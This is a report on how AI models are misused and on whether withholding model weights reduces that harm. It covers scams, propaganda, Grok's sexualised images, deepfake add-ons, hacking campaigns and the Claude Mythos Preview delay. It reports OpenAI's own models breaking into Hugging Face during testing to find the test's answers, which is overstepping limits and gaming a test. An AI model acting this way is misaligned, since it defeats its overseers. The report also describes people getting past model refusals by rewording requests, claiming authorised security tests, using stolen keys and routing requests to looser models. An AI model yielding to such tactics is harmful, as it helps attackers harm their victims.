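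In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI estimated that one scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The operation, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of invented tasks. The evidence came mostly from what the scammers typed, including daily reports on how much they hoped to extract from each man, and OpenAI couldn't verify it. In August 2026, OpenAI banned another Cambodian scam centre's accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

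Both companies rate propaganda on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to 6. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese accounts, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Their posts got almost no response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category 1. A Russian campaign built around a fake Israeli think tank also reached relatively few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

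In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a much more successful operation, in which Russian operatives had set up a research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest level of any it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

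The Russian case isn't strong evidence of harm through hosted access, because the operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published research was the original work of local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. The operatives did forge some documents with ChatGPT, but the centre could probably have done most of its work without AI. Counting every operation that used a hosted model therefore exaggerates the harm the model caused.

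OpenAI's February report suggests the same. Some of the AI-written posts in one Russian campaign got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The difference was mainly due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, which a better model would not by itself change.

### Grok and the weakest hosted service

Hosting a model gives a company ways to prevent misuse, but they work only if the company uses them. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's hosted model, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly.

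The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in that time and scaled up the results. The figure for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. *The New York Times* used a more cautious method and estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised images of women. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented, but even if only a small share had not, there would be very many victims.

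On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying customers, and the following week it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the subject didn't consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Competing chatbots refused the same kind of request. The restrictions had some effect, but a determined user could still get the images.

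Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open-weight models added a considerable risk of this harm. The comparison looks different after Grok, because when a popular hosted service makes such images on request, C is close to O for casual users. Withholding the weights of another image model then protects few people. C therefore depends heavily on the least careful provider available to the public, and a developer with good safeguards can't lower it much alone.

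Hosting still affected the response to the misuse. Researchers could count the images because Grok posted them in public. Governments knew which company to press, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI could also change the model for every user at once.

### Disguises, stolen keys and resellers

Many people who misuse models present their requests as legitimate work, as the espionage group did. One Iranian user asked Claude for malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the purpose wasn't visible. No filter can fully solve this problem, because attackers and defenders often make the same request.

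The problem is worse in biology. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity from institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Its filters reliably blocked the work they were designed to block, such as making dangerous viruses spread more easily, but they let through research on new toxins that could become either painkillers or weapons. Anthropic, which makes its money from public hosted access, concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

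Other misusers use somebody else's account. Companies that build on a hosted model identify themselves with an *API key*, a long password that their software sends with each request. Developers often leave keys in published code or apps by mistake, and thieves search for them. The French-speaking hacker ran the entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. A thief can use the model for free and sell the key afterwards. The victim is billed for the activity and at first blamed for it, because the provider's logs show it under the victim's name. Stolen keys therefore weaken the monitoring that is supposed to distinguish hosting a model from releasing its weights.

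Thieves also supply resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from Microsoft customers to sell access to hosted image generators. Buyers made images including sexual ones of celebrities. Reselling is now an established trade in countries where American companies don't offer their models. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A provider can cut off a reseller by closing its account, but the customers can look for another. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group cheated its own customers by advertising cheap access to Claude, passing their requests to a different model, and stealing their Anthropic logins.

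The trade also threatens models that aren't on public sale. A criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released. They never reached it, but they stole other companies' keys.

None of the criminals in the cases above is known to have weakened a model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service, which takes more effort than using disguise or stolen access.

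### Why hosted misuse dominates the record

Almost every known case so far involves a hosted model, but that doesn't show that most misuse does. Suppose criminals run 100 campaigns on hosted models and 100 on downloaded ones. Providers detect 30% of the campaigns on their servers, and investigators discover 2% of the others, perhaps because the police seize a computer. The public record would contain 30 cases involving hosted models and two involving downloaded ones, so hosted models would account for 94% of recorded cases but half of all campaigns. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

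Misuse of open-weight models mostly comes to light by accident. OpenAI learned that a Chinese propaganda programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines because somebody involved asked ChatGPT to polish the programme's status reports. Anthropic found a researcher running a private model alongside Claude while building software for attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan. In both cases, the provider learned about the open-weight model only because the same person also used a hosted one. People who use only downloaded weights don't appear in the providers' reports.

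Criminals sell one another tools built on both hosted and open-weight models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One passed its customers' requests to Grok, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Google's threat analysts reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a purpose-built private model, relied on several existing AI products, including Google's Gemini. These are only examples, and nobody has published a count of misuse by model type that covers hosted and downloaded models with equal care.

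Commercial interests also affect which cases of misuse become public. A provider has reasons to publicise cases it handled well and cases that reflect badly on competitors. OpenAI's June report, for example, concerned propaganda against data centres, which OpenAI needs, and false claims about OpenAI itself. A company that doesn't look for misuse has nothing to report, so a long list of cases may reflect a good investigations team more than an unusually dangerous model.

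Misuse of hosted models is overrepresented in the record because providers can see it, and that visibility is also the best argument for hosting. Anthropic discovered a researcher's plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals because the researcher discussed them with Claude for weeks. The same investigations uncovered surveillance of dissidents, attempts to evade export controls, and weapons projects in several countries. The company shared what it learned with governments and other companies where it thought this appropriate. A count of incidents doesn't show this benefit. If the same people had used downloaded weights, fewer incidents would have been recorded and less would be known about what they were doing.

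### Where banned users go

A ban prevents harm only if the user gives up or continues with a less capable model. No provider publishes the share of banned users who move to another model, and a provider couldn't easily measure it, because it can't see what people do after they leave. The individual cases show several different outcomes.

Some users return after being banned or exposed. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, including some who wanted to make the chikungunya virus more harmful, but the operator had access again within days. A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024 was using ChatGPT again a year later, along with other companies' video generators, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

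Others turn to a competitor's model. When Claude would refuse a request, the virologists' platform automatically sent it to a model with looser rules. Anthropic found a propagandist in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's service. OpenAI had already noted in October 2025 that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several models.

Some misusers manage without the hosted model. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, though it achieved very little. Its YouTube videos had at most four views when OpenAI checked.

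Banning an account also doesn't undo the work its user has finished. A consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the system kept working because it runs on local computers with a local model. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and it had built its own offline simulator before Anthropic banned the group. The group's one known test launch appears to have failed.

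Some evidence suggests that displacement leaves users worse off. The bird flu researcher worked only with Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. The Chinese propagandists in OpenAI's June report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT when they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free. OpenAI couldn't tell why. The propagandists may have found ChatGPT better or just more convenient, but either way they didn't regard the free model as an equal substitute.

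The missing share greatly affects the calculation. In the invented example, hosting stops 60 of 100 incidents a month. If the people behind half of those 60 do the same damage with another model, C is 70 instead of 40. The harm averted over a five-month delay then falls from 300 incidents to 150, and C rises above 60, the point at which withholding stopped being worthwhile.

Providers could measure how many banned users move to other hosted services by pooling details of the accounts they ban and looking for the same people. This would miss people who switch to downloaded weights, for whom the decision to withhold weights matters most.

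## How much harm do downloadable weights add?

Downloadable weights have clearly worsened the problem of sexual images of children, and of adults who never agreed to appear in them. Researchers have been counting these images, and the models that produce them, since 2023. The evidence on hacking is thinner. Investigators have described only a few attacks in detail, and they often can't tell whether the attacker had downloaded the model or was using it on somebody else's servers. For biological weapons, there are tests of what models can do, but no known attacks involving a model.

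### Child abuse images made offline

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets websites to remove them, published an early count in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). It studied one forum on the dark web, which hides users' identities. In a single month, users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts set aside those that showed no children or were plainly legal, then assessed the other 11,108. They judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law, about one in seven of all the AI images posted that month. Of the criminal images, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

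The forum was devoted to child abuse, so the result can't be scaled up to the wider internet. Its users' choice of tools is more informative. Dan Sexton, the foundation's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2023) that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI with DALL-E, appeared to have blocked misuse more successfully. Offenders favoured Stable Diffusion, which anyone could legally download and run at home without an internet connection.

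The foundation's later figures show that the material changed as new models came out. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 criminal AI images and videos for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, so the total rose by about 15%, from about 7,000 in 2024. But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about a third. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and analysts saw offenders start using them at once. The foundation cautions that its counts also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the rise in videos is a poor measure of how much more material exists. AI images remain a small share of all the abuse material it handles.

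Many offenders refuse to use hosted AI services. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open models remain their "tool of choice". Analysts saw members of dark-web forums warn one another against hosted services such as Grok's image generator, and some forums ban people who use them. Members worry that a company will keep their data and that somebody could trace it to them. A hosted service with weak safeguards may therefore satisfy casual users, but not people with these worries.

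Open weights also let offenders customize the model. They mostly use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file that changes the results without changing the original weights. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 add-ons and other custom models on one forum. Some reproduced the faces of known abuse victims. Offenders have trained add-ons on pictures of a woman, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. No company sees the training pictures, and the add-on file is small enough to share privately.

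### Models of real people

The same technique works for adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted openly shared deepfake models, meaning models altered to depict a particular person. They listed every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. There were 34,439 by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

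Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Making such a variant takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a good home graphics card.

The study can't establish how many sexual images resulted. It relies on names, tags and descriptions, because the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to run the models. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Those shares probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people and makers have reason to be discreet. A single download can produce any number of images or none, and the download count excludes models that people exchange in private.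 The 14.9 million downloads show that demand was large and that the weights easily met it. These figures support the 2024 judgment by Kapoor and colleagues that the marginal risk of such images was considerable.

### Why safer versions didn't replace the old ones

Stability AI later released a version of Stable Diffusion that was less suitable for sexual images. TechInformed reported in 2023 that the foundation's researchers had seen offenders complain about the change. But offenders could keep using older versions. People were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month around the start of 2025, more than two years after Stable Diffusion first came out, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

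Most of those users presumably had ordinary purposes. Of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants in the study, 3.7% had names that advertised sexual content and 7.3% depicted real people. The old version stayed available to everyone, including the minority the new one was meant to stop.

Websites can still make harmful variants harder to find. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making realistic pictures of minors on either site they studied. Civitai's rules on images of adults were looser, and it removed little.

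New releases still added harm even though Stable Diffusion was already widely available. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model that makes better images, and the number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped. By December makers were uploading almost 2,400 a month. In the hand-labelled group, users downloaded Flux deepfake models about 722,000 times within roughly five months of Flux's release, compared with 759,000 downloads of Stable Diffusion deepfake models over more than two years.

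That comparison exaggerates the effect of Flux. The researchers found variants by searching for "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, and many older variants probably have names without these terms. The hand-labelled deepfake models account for only about a tenth of the downloads in the celebrity count. Still, the jump in August suggests that a better model attracted more people to the same misuse, and that Black Forest Labs could not have assumed its release was harmless just because Stable Diffusion already existed.

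### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

No comparable count exists for language models, so the best evidence on their marginal harm comes from tests before release. In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

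They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialised questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, put mistakes into published laboratory instructions so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

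| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Usually the best, often by little |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking, professional-level challenges | Worse | No comparison |
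| Hacking, simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | No comparison |

The retraining helped much more in biology than in hacking, partly because the original model had refused some of the biology questions but none of the hacking tasks. It failed the hacking tasks for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

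OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used the results before it published the weights. The company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. An internal safety group concluded that even strong retraining did not raise it to that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

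On this evidence, gpt-oss added little to what was available in August 2025. The comparison with other open models may even overstate what it added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. The comparison with hosted models may understate it. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that had no refusals, which the public could not use, to approximate what a patient user might get through jailbreaks. This baseline assumes that a hosted model's safeguards prevent nothing. If they prevent something, open weights add more than the difference in scores indicates.

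A later test suggests that closed models' safeguards do prevent some misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. A determined user might still have got past those refusals, since another group found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two other hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

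These tests can't show whether anyone would attempt an attack, or whether good answers about laboratory work would let a beginner do that work. The retrained gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. For hacking, the verdict was soon out of date. In OpenAI's tests, no model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten runs. The OpenAI researchers had warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

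### Did monitoring keep attackers away?

Hosting may protect against misuse more through providers' records than through models' refusals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that until June 2026, a criminal could open fake accounts and talk a hosted model into helping with an attack, but the provider kept a record. If anyone discovered the attack later, that record would expose the criminal's methods, aims and targets. Saxe thinks this risk deterred attacks and limited attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

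In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed the risk. It was the first open-weight model that many people thought could carry out long tasks by itself. Training it to accept any request should be trivial, and it runs on eight high-end accelerators in "a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expected a black market in unmonitored access to such models, and thought heavily automated attacks were likely before the end of the year. He concluded that defenders should get the best closed models, even if some attackers get them too.

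Saxe relied on users' reports that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI later found that it was four to seven months behind in hacking. This does little to weaken his argument, which depends only on GLM-5.2 being able to work through a long attack as well as Opus 4.5 could. It did so in AISI's simulated network.

The deterrent is harder to demonstrate. If it works, C in the formula is low for a reason that refusal tests can't detect, and O rises sharply when a good enough open-weight model appears. The clearest support comes from the abuse forums, where people say they avoid hosted models for fear of being traced. The evidence on hackers is mixed. Anthropic's records include many who used its models despite that risk, but a provider has no records of those who stayed away.

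*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions that left the model to work out the details. He said the work was authorised. The two models objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got his way by rewording the request. He seems to have been too careless for logs to deter him, since he edited his CV, with his full name on it, on a server that he had broken into and was using for his attacks. Uren argues that the hacker could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running locally, but the hosted models had given him nearly everything he asked for.

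### Attacks with open-weight models in 2026

If Saxe is right, attackers should have started moving to downloaded weights after June 2026. The published cases include no clear example of this move, and they show how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack.

| Attack | Model | Where the model ran | How investigators learned this |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies, reported in June | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Their developers' servers | Files on a server the hacker used |
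| More than 460 targets in several countries, published in July | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's servers | Logs and settings the hacker exposed by accident |
| Taiwan's government, July | Unnamed "public AI models" | Unknown | An archive of the attackers' files |
| Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | OpenAI's test systems | OpenAI's own announcement |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the best-documented attack with an open-weight model. A Chinese-speaking hacker using the name "knaithe" connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands. In a session on 7 May, the model looked for computers running a certain product, failed to break in, and switched to another product. It found 25,209 installations of the second product in China, sampled about 100 and identified three with a known flaw. It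 failed there too, because the forms it needed required a login. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 could name the model because the agent made a mistake. When the hacker asked it to share a file, it opened the whole home directory to the internet, including passwords, target lists and records of its own sessions. Those files showed that the hacker had used DeepSeek through the company's hosted service, where DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account. The hacker could therefore have carried out the same attack if DeepSeek had never published the model's weights.

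The hacker connected to DeepSeek directly, but also tried American models through an intermediary that made the requests harder to trace. OpenAI refused some requests and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same person. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. This fits a narrower version of Saxe's argument, in which logs deter people only when they expect the company to act on them. A lenient hosted service may then be as attractive as downloaded weights and much easier to use.

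The attack on Taiwan did far more damage. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how up to eight agents at a time compromised 85 government accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and went on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack from an archive of 1,395 files. Dream didn't name the country, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Taiwan's government confirmed the attack the next day, without mentioning China.

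News reports connected this attack with "open-source AI", which could refer to the model or to the software directing it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* traces the attackers' system to Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two free, open-source programs that can direct a hosted model as easily as a downloaded one. The attackers also had to tell the model that they were conducting an authorised security test. That suggests it still had its safeguards, which would fit a hosted model or an open-weight one that nobody had retrained. Dream's evidence that the operators wrote in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland is about who they were rather than which model they used, and no second company has confirmed their identity.

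Tenable found that the methods in these attacks were familiar, including guessing weak passwords and using known flaws, but the agents could work faster and on more targets at once. Attackers can get that speed and scale from any capable model with few refusals, whoever holds the weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that downloaded weights haven't mattered, because investigators depend on attackers making mistakes like knaithe's. Cost may also have slowed attackers. A reader who commented on Saxe's article was surprised that so few attackers had adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which had been downloadable since April. The reader guessed that such large models were still too difficult to run, and that the companies that rent them out monitor how customers use them.

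### The Hugging Face intrusion

Open weights had a clearer effect on the defence in the July attack on Hugging Face. An AI agent uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the company's servers. The agent collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a record of more than 17,000 actions. The company's staff had to work out what it had reached and which of its actions were decoys.

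Hugging Face's staff first gave the records to hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords in the records had to leave the company. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* points out that the defenders were the only people in the incident who had to follow a usage policy.

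This benefit was real but limited. The hosted models were capable enough, but Hugging Face needed one that would not refuse its requests. A provider could have met much of that need by letting approved investigators use a less restricted version, although that would have meant sending the passwords outside the company. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they are attacked, which is easier for a company with its own accelerators than for most victims of hacking.

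Other defenders use open weights. Uren mentions security researchers who use open models to find flaws, even though these models are weaker than the best closed ones. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims, since Hugging Face had engineers who could put a new model to work over a few days, while a hospital usually has to wait for a supplier.

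When Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attackers were instead OpenAI's own models, one of them unreleased. They had broken in while being tested, to look for the test's answers. This kind of harm occurs whether or not the developer later publishes the weights, so withholding them can't prevent it. It counts in both O and C and doesn't affect the difference between them.

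### Which harms depend on the weights

Offenders who make sexual images rely heavily on open weights because they want to train the model on a particular person, most hosted services refuse to help, and the software runs on an ordinary computer. Those who seek images of children also have strong reasons to fear a provider's logs. Withholding another image model would not undo the existing harm, because the weights already released will stay in circulation, but the jump after Flux suggests that releasing another could make matters worse.

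Downloadable weights have added little documented harm in hacking. Hackers can get a great deal of help from a hosted model by giving it a plausible story, and lenient providers require even less. The strongest open models also need expensive hardware. This could change if models as capable as GLM-5.2 become small enough for a home computer, or if the black market that Saxe predicted makes them easy to rent without supervision. Most fraud and propaganda doesn't require the best models or privately run ones. Scammers already use hosted chatbots to translate their messages, and propagandists mainly lack an audience, which having the weights doesn't give them.

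The harm that downloadable weights add in biology could eventually look more like their effect on image abuse than on hacking. The companies with the strictest filters apply them most firmly to biology, so an equally capable open-weight model without filters would help someone misusing biology more than it would help a hacker. In August 2025 the best open models were probably not good enough for that to matter much. SaferAI's results suggest that they have since come closer, but nobody has published a retraining study of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 like OpenAI's.

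## What did withholding Claude Mythos Preview buy?

No open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits until 143 days after Anthropic announced it. During that time, the organisations with access found thousands of serious flaws in their own software, but outsiders can confirm only about 200 fixes in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented a wave of attacks. Since a comparable open-weight model came out, the known harm has been smaller than the most severe warnings in April suggested.

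### From April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later the company began selling Fable 5, which the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with extra safeguards. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

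| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to about 50 organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
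| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, matching Mythos Preview took 143 days, or about 4.7 months. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview, it took 185 days, or 6.1 months. The end date is also slightly uncertain. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, but not yet those of the full model.

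A leak doesn't seem to have shortened the delay, since people were still discussing a leak of the Mythos Preview weights as a hypothetical in October. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never reached one. Anyone who got into an approved partner's account would have had hosted access that Anthropic could revoke, not a copy of the model.

Z.ai's own two-week delay was a small staged release, with selected security partners using GLM-5.3 first. The company said it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that these controls included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios.

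The safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two weeks was also too short to repair much.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that it is much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws.

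Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Several older tests also couldn't show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum.

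Results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also seem to differ between the two versions. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But it failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. Epoch notes that the April version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. As in AISI's tests of open-weight models, neither network had active defenders.

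The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch found that 21 large organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the increase, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much running them.

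Some people had already found similar flaws without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs by other means, often at lower cost. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This claim is weaker evidence if AISLE gave the models only the faulty piece of code, because much of the work is finding that code.

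Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. The developers did value the low number of false alarms. Epoch thinks this may be the model's main practical advantage for defenders, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

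On this evidence, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied attackers its new ability to build exploits. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, and they could already do much of that with models anyone could buy access to. This supports the decision to withhold, but it also means Glasswing shouldn't get full credit for every flaw its partners found.

### Was GLM-5.3 a match?

Anthropic treated GLM-5.3 as roughly a match for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. They cited a 17 September assessment in which CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But the best open-weight model could still be well behind Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a free rival with poor safeguards.

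Z.ai's own results, published with *GLM-5.3*, allow a closer comparison. In CyberGym, a model tries to crash old versions of programs by using known flaws. ExploitBench uses the 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier to measure how far a model gets towards full control of a program. ExploitGym counts complete exploits in 869 tasks, with a limit of six hours per task in these results.

| Model | CyberGym, % | ExploitBench, % | ExploitGym, tasks solved |
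|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest score on CyberGym, but this shows little. Epoch suspects the best models have reached the practical maximum on that test. The test also gives the model a description of each flaw, so it doesn't measure the ability to find unknown ones.

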